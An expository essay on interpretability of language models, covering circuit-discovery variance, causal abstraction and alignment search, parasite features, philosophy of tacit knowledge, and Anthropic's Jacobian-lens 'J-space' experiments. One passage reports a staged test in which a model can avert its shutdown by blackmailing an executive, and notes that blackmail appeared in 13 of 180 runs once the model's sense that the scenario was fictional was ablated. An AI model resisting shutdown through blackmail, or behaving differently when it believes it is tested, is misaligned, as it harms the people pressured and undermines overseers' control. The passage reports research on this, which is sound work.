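Researchers can't easily tell from a single search whether a capacity has one circuit or several. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the usual procedure collects examples of a task and returns one circuit for all of them. It doesn't check whether the model processes the examples the same way. If the model uses two mechanisms, the procedure can't return a separate circuit for each.

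The circuit found also depends on the sentences used to find it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a popular search method finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new sentences from the same source. A modified method gave more stable circuits that were about as faithful, so the original method was causing some of the variation. But the paper also found that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits, and a better method wouldn't remove that difference.

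Two other results conflict about what the variation means. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs and found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. On this account, each search samples one of many equivalent circuits, and the apparent specialisation is illusory. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied analysts' choices, such as how to ablate and how to measure success, on one task in GPT-2 small. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42, but their functions agreed hardly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance). The results may conflict because the studies varied different things. Either way, the fact that two circuits both do well on a task doesn't show that they do it in the same way.

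Some circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the parts that distinguish animate from inanimate things. Three searches with different random seeds and examples found circuits that shared 86 to 100 percent of their connections on average. Ablating the 20 top-ranked parts cut accuracy to between 2 and 11 percent in four models, while ablating comparison sets left it above 80 percent. Self-repair evidently did little to restore the ability.

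Stability also depends on the size of the circuit's parts. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran five searches for the circuit that detects repeated sequences in ESM-3, a protein model. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. A claim about which heads belong to the circuit could therefore be well supported even when a claim about its neurons is not.

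Different models can use the same method with different components. A 2024 study by Curt Tigges and others, cited in Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), found that Pythia models of all sizes complete sentences like the one about Anna in a consistent way, though larger models use more components. Sun and Toneva's measure of whether two models share a method averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) likewise found different circuits in three models with different architectures, each with about a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues' circuit is thus a reasonable guide to a larger GPT-2 but a poor one to Pythia, even though both families can do the task.

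### Where the capacity belongs

Claiming that a circuit produced a particular answer requires less evidence than claiming that the capacity belongs to that circuit. For the first claim, researchers need to record what the circuit contributed in the intact network and show that the answer changes when they remove that contribution and prevent other parts from compensating. GPT-2's name mover heads probably meet this standard for many of Wang and colleagues' sentences.

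A capacity, which covers many inputs, belongs to a single circuit if repeated searches find the same parts and removing them destroys the capacity, while removing other sets of parts of the same size does not. The animacy circuit comes close to meeting these conditions, at least for the kinds of sentences tested. If the capacity survives the removal of any one circuit but not the removal of all of them, it belongs to the set of circuits. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that this is common in language models, where several coalitions of mechanisms can each be sufficient without any being necessary. One circuit from the set can explain why the model output "Anna" in one case, but not why it would still have done so without that circuit.

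Sometimes there is no small set to find, because the capacity includes recognising when to use a circuit. The last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active in tables of astronomical measurements as well as in citations and plain sums. In each case the model must first determine that addition is needed and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this across such varied text. The two routes they describe explain how Claude adds 36 and 59 to get 95, but on present evidence the capacity to add whenever a text calls for it belongs to the whole network.

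## If a network's states match an algorithm's variables, does it represent them?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That describes an algorithm, a fixed series of steps with intermediate values such as the carried digit. Many algorithms give the same sums, so you can't tell from correct answers which one a network uses. To find out, researchers look for states inside the network that behave like a particular algorithm's intermediate values.

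Causal abstraction is a theory of what counts as a match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know, in one sense, every causal fact about a network, because they have all its weights. But they lack a simpler account that people can follow and that is still true of the network.

### Adding three numbers

The standard example, from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), is a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. A person might add the first two, remember the result, then add the third. Written as an algorithm with one intermediate variable *S*, this is:

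*S* = *x* + *y*

output = *S* + *z*

Researchers then propose an alignment map, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies how to read the variable's value from that part's activity. Suppose their map assigns *S* to a group of neurons, *L*.

They test the hypothesis with interchange interventions, which are activation patching done on the network and the algorithm in parallel. They run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace *L*'s activity with its activity on (4, 5, 6). They make the matching change in the algorithm, replacing *S* with its value on (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also gives 12, instead of its usual 6, the swap confirms the hypothesis.

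One such swap is weak evidence because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the corresponding number in (1, 2, 3), so the network would give 12 whichever two numbers *L* added. Using (4, 5, 7) instead separates these possibilities.

| What *L* holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y*, as proposed | 12 | 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 13 |
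| *x* + *z* | 12 | 13 |
| *x* alone | 9 | 9 |

If the network gives 13, the swap refutes the hypothesis, even though the network still adds correctly in ordinary use.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Three digits allow a million ordered pairs of inputs, and over all of them a network that stored *y* + *z* in *L* would agree with the proposed algorithm only 6.7 percent of the time. At 100 percent, it makes no difference whether someone changes the network and then translates the result, or translates first and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. If τ is the translation and *i* is a change to the network:

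τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after τ(*i*)

If every swap matches, any information *L* carries about *z* doesn't affect the answer, even if a probe can find *z* there. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT that judges how two sentences are logically related, and found that it partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm from logic. An older type of network, which was right 46 percent of the time compared with BERT's 88 percent, showed no such structure.

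### How distributed alignment search finds a map

A hypothesis can fail because the researchers looked at the wrong units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 1 for true or 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

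*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. Suppose someone proposes that *h*₁ holds *p*. On the input (0, 1), *h*₁ is −0.34 and *h*₂ is 0.94. Copying *h*₁ from a run on (1, 1) raises it to 0.60, so the total is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The matching change in the algorithm sets *p* to true, and since *q* is already true, the algorithm outputs "true".

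The neurons hold *p* and *q* rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back makes the first coordinate exactly *p*, and copying that coordinate gives the right answer every time.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed. It starts with an arbitrary rotation. For each pair of inputs, it rotates the activations from both runs, copies the coordinates assigned to the variable from one run into the other, reverses the rotation, and lets the network finish. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more likely. Researchers choose how many coordinates each variable gets, although the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too.

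Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if both pairs match or both differ, and "false" otherwise. The search found a rotation with 100 percent accuracy for an algorithm that first computes whether each pair matches and then checks whether the two results are the same.

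### With a free choice of map, everything matches

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between a network's states and an algorithm's variables to be a rotation, or even linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved, under five assumptions, that researchers who may use any invertible map at each layer can match any network to any algorithm for the task it performs.

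- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. This is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows how the proof works. Every input produces a different activation at every layer, so the activation at any layer identifies *x*, *y* and *z*. A complicated enough map can therefore encode all three in a single coordinate, which is enough to calculate *S*, and it can encode all three in each of the other coordinates too.

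Swapping one coordinate then creates a combination that no real input produces. For (1, 2, 3) with *S* from (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives 12, so the map must turn this combination back into an activation that makes the network output 12. There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many inputs and swaps, so there is always an unused one. The map's builder picks one for each swap, working through the network layer by layer. Every swap then agrees with the algorithm because the map already contains the algorithm's answers. The same construction would work for an algorithm that starts with *y* + *z*.

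A map like this is close to a lookup table, and proving that it exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks to serve as maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy for a network with random weights. They also tested sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, using an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the order of the names. Their maps perfectly matched this algorithm to Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Random networks can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the maps must have supplied the computation that the networks lacked.

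Matches were much harder to find for an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the rest in one step. Every kind of map stayed near 50 percent, the level of guessing. A map trained on only 1,000 examples could match that algorithm on more than 99 percent of them, but this looks like memorisation.

### Does a rock run every program?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem with "triviality" arguments published by the philosophers Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. Putnam and Searle argued against the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever its states map onto the program's states. Suppose a program passes through states A, B and A again. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of states, and someone can label its state at noon A, its state at one o'clock B, and its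 state at two o'clock A. If such a mapping were enough, the rock would have run the program, and with other labels it would have run a different one.

The labels describe only what the rock did, not what it would have done if the program had received another input. David Chalmers proposed a stricter standard in the 1990s. Under it, each component of a program's state needs its own physical part, and those parts must affect one another as the components do. Interchange interventions test for this kind of causal match. The theorem shows that this standard still excludes very little if the map is unrestricted.

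If some map matches an algorithm to a network, Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the network implements the algorithm, because the map would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. They think a good computational explanation should also help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training.

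Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we explain this by saying that the child judges whether the two items in each pair are the same and then compares the judgements. If this explanation is right, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If such a child fails, the state we took to represent sameness represented, at best, sameness within a narrower range of things.

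In their account, an intermediate state gets its content largely from its role in the algorithm, so it matters which maps between states and variables count. They describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair of objects matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing in it computes whether the second pair matches, but this can be deduced from the other two results, so an invertible map aligns the circuit with the algorithm that judges both pairs. It would be odd to explain the circuit's success by saying that it represents whether the second pair matches.

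Harding's criteria also require that misrepresentation be possible, and a perfect match leaves no room for it. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. As in Fodor's disjunction problem, an algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, so the network would never be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, perhaps because it predicts better or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error. If so, what a state represents can't depend only on which algorithm fits best.

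### Which maps should count?

Most researchers allow only linear maps because they assume that networks store contents along directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found some support for this. As the largest Pythia model they used learned the task with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while their most complex map was nearly perfect from the start.

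They also trained networks to follow one of two algorithms for a logic problem. At the second layer, linear maps matched the right algorithm perfectly and the wrong one only 65 to 75 percent of the time. Non-linear maps matched both almost perfectly. The training had forced the networks to store the variables in particular neurons, where a linear map could easily find them, so the linear maps' success in telling the algorithms apart is less impressive than it sounds.

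Some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which an activation's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. They know of no such variable in a pretrained large language model, but a rule that allows only linear maps could make one hard to find.

Researchers could instead prefer simple maps without requiring them to be linear. They would then need to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same dispute about powerful probes.

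Testing the map on new kinds of input seems more promising, because it doesn't assume anything about how the network stores its variables. In the experiments with names, the training and test sentences shared some names. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for the test, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random network. For the trained network, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one did fairly well. But a map that works for new names might fail on a new type of sentence.

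### Two algorithms in six neurons

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute this by checking whether at least one input is true and whether both are, or by checking whether only the first is true and whether only the second is.

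Two candidate algorithms each matched groups of neurons in several places in this network, with 100 percent accuracy. When the search started with circuits and interpreted them afterwards, many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and each allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but name different algorithms or different places. Some of these explanations may not really conflict, since a network can hold a value in two places or compute more values than it needs. But a perfect score for one algorithm is no evidence against another that scores equally well. The example is also an easy test to pass, because four possible inputs allow only 16 ordered pairs. A harder task gives more chances to refute an algorithm, though a larger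 network has more places where one might match by accident. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either settle for explanations that predict and control the network or add further criteria.

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

A linear map can match a network to an algorithm the network doesn't use, even when the map works on held-out examples. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A language model has directions that separate "man" from "woman" and others that change a verb's number. They found a linear map for Pythia-1B that combines these directions, so that swapping the subject's gender pushes the verb towards singular or plural. They call the result a parasite feature.

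This works because a linear map can read a variable along one direction, *m*, and write it along another, *c*. A swap changes the activation to:

*h*′ = *h* + (*m*·(*s* − *h*))*c*

Here *h* is the original activation, *s* is the activation from the other run, and *m·c* = 1. In a rotation, *m* and *c* must be the same.

An invented network shows how this could produce a false claim about carrying. One coordinate, *a*, is 1 when the last digits of a sum add up to more than 9 and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Another, *b*, is normally 0, but moving it to −3 or 3 lowers or raises the answer by 10. Let *m* be (1, 0) and *c* be (1, 1.5). The network is adding 27 and 64, so (*a*, *b*) is (1, 0), and the researchers copy in the carry from 18 + 11, where it is (−1, 0):

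(1, 0) − 2(1, 1.5) = (−1, −3)

The answer drops from 91 to 81, as it would if someone using the schoolbook method forgot to carry the 1. The reverse swap changes the answer from 29 to 39. Yet the network never uses *a* to add. A rotation couldn't have done this, because here it could move *b* by at most 1.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier researchers had failed to align a carry variable with the model using rotations, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. Deleting the plane the map identified lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1 percent. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair might hide some of the damage.

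Moving activations within the plane gave more telling evidence. Sums with and without a carry lay in separate clusters, but moving an activation from one cluster to the other didn't change the answer. The answer changed by 10 only in regions that ordinary sums didn't occupy. In the same type of map for real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

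The unmodified model doesn't follow the false rule about gender, so that rule is easy to expose without any of this. Llama's sums are a harder case because its ordinary answers match the schoolbook method's. Parasite features include the misleading patches Makelov and colleagues described, but they can also arise when the network normally uses both directions for other purposes.

### What a match leaves open about the part

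Suppose the map is simple and works on new kinds of input, and ordinary activations lie where the algorithm implies they should. Together, these are good evidence that, on inputs of the kind tested, the whole network reaches its answers by a process with the algorithm's causal structure. The claim is about the whole network because the effect of each swap depends on what the later layers do with the copied state. With different later layers, the same state might not match any of the algorithm's variables.

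The match reveals less about the state itself. Suppose *L* in the adding network holds *x* and *y* separately, and a later layer adds them. All million swaps would agree with the hypothesis that *L* holds *x* + *y*, because copying the 4 and the 5 also transfers their sum. A perfect score shows that *L* carries enough information to determine the sum, but the network may not have added *x* and *y* yet.

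Geiger, Wu and colleagues matched a language model perfectly to an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But closer analysis showed that the matching state was a "data structure" that held the two words separately and did not encode the relation. In the network that compared pairs of objects, they could not break the states down this way, which is better evidence that those states represent sameness itself.

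Researchers could check the adding network in the same way. If *L* stores *x* and *y* separately, researchers should be able to copy *x* alone from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), and the network should output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If *L* stores only the sum, its activity should be the same for 4 + 5 as for 2 + 7, and there would be no separate *x* to copy.

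## When does a part's information belong to the whole model?

The adding network uses the sum in *L* only to add *z* to it. Someone who works out that 4 + 5 is 9 can also say the answer aloud, compare it with a receipt, or notice that it is odd. So it seems natural to say that the person knows the sum, but that only a part of the network holds it. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference, mostly by comparing people's beliefs with the information that parts of their brains use.

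### Information that only one system can use

English speakers can hear that "the dogs barks" is wrong. Many linguists think this is because speakers' brains store rules of grammar, even though most speakers can't state them. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that these stored rules are subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief, because people can usually say what they believe, and their beliefs combine to produce new ones. Suppose someone believes that if English has a certain rule, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. They will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if they also believe that English has the rule, but not if their brain merely uses the rule to process sentences.

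Gareth Evans made a similar point in 1981 about a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. The rat uses this information only to avoid the food, whereas a person who believes that a food is poisonous can refuse it, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans added a requirement called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that Anna is tired must also be able to think that Anna is rich, if they know what being rich is, and that Tom is tired, if they can think about Tom.

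These ideas suggest global availability as a criterion for language models. Information in a part belongs to the whole model to the extent that the model can use it for many purposes, including answering questions about it and drawing conclusions from it.

### Tacit knowledge

Some states fall between a rat's aversion and a belief. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has a separate state for each of the 20 words and uses those to work out what each sentence means. Both understand all 100 sentences, but if each loses one state, the memoriser loses one sentence and the other speaker loses ten.

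The philosopher Martin Davies developed this into an account of tacit knowledge. On his account, the speaker with 20 states tacitly knows what a name means because one state is the common cause of her understanding all ten sentences that contain the name. The state can still be subdoxastic, or below the level of belief, because it only has to contribute to understanding those sentences.

In 1990 Davies set three conditions for attributing tacit knowledge to a network. Its states must have meanings (semantic description). They must also have physical properties that go with those meanings and determine what the states cause (syntactic structure). When several performances follow one pattern, a single mechanism must produce them all (causal systematicity). Davies denied that neural networks could acquire tacit knowledge, but Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that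 the architecture of language models lets them meet all three conditions. Budding called the evidence preliminary in the talk *Investigating LLMs internal processing through tacit knowledge*.

Researchers can test whether several answers share a cause by changing one internal state and seeing which answers change together. If a model's answers about France's capital, language and continent all depend on one state that represents France, changing that state should alter all three.

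Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four stricter standards for judging whether an internal state that seems to track the truth of statements is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can meet these standards to different degrees.

- Accuracy: the state is usually right about subjects on which the model should be well informed.
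- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Even a state that met all four conditions might affect only which word the model writes next. The model couldn't then report that state, so researchers have to test for global availability separately.

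### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers ran such tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel, and that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers first looked for states that the model could put into words, then tested whether those states had the other properties of a workspace.

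They found the states with a new method, the Jacobian lens. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream's vector *h* at position *t* in a middle layer. This changes the final layer's vector *z* at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of *z* changes for a small change in each entry of *h*. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over many positions in 1,000 texts:

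*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read an activation, they replace all the remaining layers with *J*, then apply the model's usual last step, in which a matrix *U* gives every token a score:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging matters because a state that represents France might promote "Paris" in a text about capitals and "euro" in a text about money. Over many texts, these context-specific effects should shrink compared with the general tendency to promote "France".

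Each row of *UJ* is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of weighted sums that use only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it. At the layers measured, these components accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

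The main intervention exchanges two concepts. If an activation contains an amount *a* of the vector *v*₁ for "Spanish" and an amount *b* of the vector *v*₂ for "French", the swap is:

*h*′ = *h* + (*b* − *a*)*v*₁ + (*a* − *b*)*v*₂

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, this removes 2.5 units of "Spanish" and adds 2.5 of "French". Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

### Report, control and reasoning

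Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model can report what is in the J-space, control it on request, reason with it, and use the same content for different purposes, and whether routine processing works without the J-space.

To test how Sonnet 4.5 reports its thoughts, researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This is unsurprising because the lens selects directions that make the model produce particular words, so they also derived a vector for each concept without the lens and split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the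 remainder at the same strength.

To test control, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. Instructions to ignore a concept made it appear less often than instructions to focus on it. But merely mentioning a concept or sum was almost as effective as asking the model to focus on it, so much of this apparent control may be a response to the words in the prompt.

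The evidence about reasoning is stronger. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, which the prompt doesn't name. "Spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

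Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number, and not just that the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for 8. In a further test on 90 questions, the researchers found vectors for the unspoken concepts without the lens. Swapping the J-space components of these vectors changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainders. When they swapped the remainders but held the relevant J-space values at their normal level, the success rate fell from 28 percent to 6 percent, so most of the remainders' effect had gone through the J-space.

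The test of flexible use closely resembles Davies's test for a common cause. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its states for them may not line up with the vectors for number words.

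### What the model can do without it

To test which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. They spared tokens the model was already likely to produce next, to avoid blocking the answer itself.

With the widest band, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. But it did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

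The experiment removed only ten vectors at a time and left some of the active ones in place, so the surviving abilities might depend on what remained. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for the public, overstates the removal by describing it as "deleting the J-space entirely".

The J-space also seems to influence what the model does. In one staged scenario, an AI system can try to prevent its shutdown by blackmailing an executive. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it read the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for these and related words, it did so in 13 of 180 runs. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the effect is probably real but hard to interpret. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form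 a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, he points out that removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what it writes while reasoning affects what it does next.

### Naming French while writing Spanish

In the most revealing experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model one of several tasks and a passage whose language the text never named. They swapped the passage's language for another at the tokens of the question.

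| Task with a Spanish passage | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

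Across eight passages, the answers in the top four rows followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the swap had little effect on the tasks in the last two rows. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every kind of task, so a researcher who only read the lens could not have known that the model uses this state to name the language but apparently not to continue the text.

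After the swap, does the model represent the passage as Spanish? It answers questions about authors and currency as if the passage were French, so it hasn't just confused two names. But it also continues the passage in Spanish. Continuing text is what language models first learn to do, so it would be odd to dismiss this as something only a part of the model does.

A pianist can play a piece correctly in E flat while believing it is in F. We would say the pianist is mistaken about the key but knows how to play the piece. The information that guides the pianist's fingers is subdoxastic, because it doesn't correct the mistaken belief. Similarly, the altered model as a whole can write Spanish, but whatever information keeps it writing Spanish isn't available when it answers questions about the language.

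That comparison assumes that some state outside the J-space represents the passage as Spanish. The model might not need one. Spanish words make further Spanish words likely, so the model could continue the passage using many small regularities, without representing the language as Spanish. To find out, researchers could look for a state outside the J-space where an alteration makes the model continue in French while still naming the language as Spanish.

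The swap also left the passage untouched. As the model continued the text, its attention heads could still collect information from the Spanish words, including any "Spanish" in the J-space at those positions. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the J-space at the question, but it might depend on the J-space elsewhere.

In the unaltered model, the information that the passage is Spanish is available for naming the language and for several kinds of inference, and these uses agree. By the standard of global availability, the information belongs to the whole model. After the swap, the model treats the passage as Spanish in some tasks and as French in others, so a plain yes or no would be misleading, and it is better to list the tasks in which it does each.

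### A list of words is not yet a thought

Evans's generality constraint is harder to test with the lens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal how the model connects them. The lens could give the same list for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The France experiment shows that one content can serve several purposes, but the constraint also requires the model to combine contents into different thoughts. Answering questions about unfamiliar combinations would be evidence that the model can do this, but that evidence would come from the whole model's behaviour.

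The lens can also find only concepts that have a single-token name, so blackmail appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some of the lists, and they don't know whether the first third of the layers lacks readable content because of the model or because the lens fails there. If the lens doesn't find a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model can't use it widely.

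The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They call tasks that the model can still do without it "automatic", and suggest that the term could be defined this way. But then the finding that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition. It is informative only if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before testing them, as they could reasonably do for continuing a text and naming its language.

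### One workspace or many separate routes?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the work a landmark. They think the J-space meets their criterion of global availability, and they compare its limits with those of human introspection, citing the mismatch between how Claude adds and how it says it adds. They also point out that the brain sustains a workspace's contents through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. Another difference they note is that around 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, while people can usually hold three or four items in mind. But those vectors often belong to one topic, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any time.

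Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims of increasing strength. A model might have a set of widely usable states, those states might also form a unified stream, and that stream might be a workspace of the kind the theory describes. They find strong evidence for the set but only suggestive evidence for the stream. The lens selects directions that affect the model's words across many contexts, so it isn't surprising that these directions have unusually wide effects, even if each works through a different mechanism.

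A set is enough to support the claim that the model has the information that a passage is Spanish. It may not be enough for Stich's test, which requires pieces of information to combine. If states useful for arithmetic and states useful for stories never affected each other, each could be widely usable even though the model couldn't draw a conclusion from both. Results on the multi-step questions show that some information does combine, but mostly along short chains within one subject.

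In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the writer Erik Hoel objects to the workspace label altogether. He argues that the researchers dropped most of global workspace theory's requirements and kept those that naturally go along with being able to report something. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't undermine the swaps. A state could make a model say "spider" without affecting how many legs it reports, so the effect on the number is a further finding. Global availability also doesn't depend on whether the result deserves to be called a workspace or whether the model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the latter.

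### Replication in Qwen

Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 texts to compute the lens. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling it to hold something in mind had moderate success. They also reproduced the results on finding intermediate concepts in multilingual questions and in text with typos. But they couldn't reproduce the results for poetry or arithmetic, which Nanda says may reflect their own mistakes or a less capable model. *JLence* reimplements the method for smaller Qwen and Gemma models on a single Mac, so others can check it with little compute.

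Results were harder to interpret for questions that require two facts. If a model has to find the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might identify France and then look up its capital. Or it might take a shortcut, combining a general direction for French things with one for capital cities without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" could change the answer in either case. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, and Nanda suspects that the questions were easy enough for the model to take the shortcut. The timing of the swaps in Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against this explanation for that model. Nanda concludes that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, which the lens finds only approximately.

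Nanda's group also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Steering away from them made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay. These results are preliminary, but they illustrate how much the lens depends on a model's vocabulary. An English-language model might have a similar state that the lens can't find because no single token names it.

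### Does the model know how long its lines are?

The same information can be outside the J-space during one task and inside it during another. A model continuing fixed-width text has to track the length of each line to know where to break it. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens while the model did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every position didn't move the line breaks. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. They found the same pattern across eleven passages.

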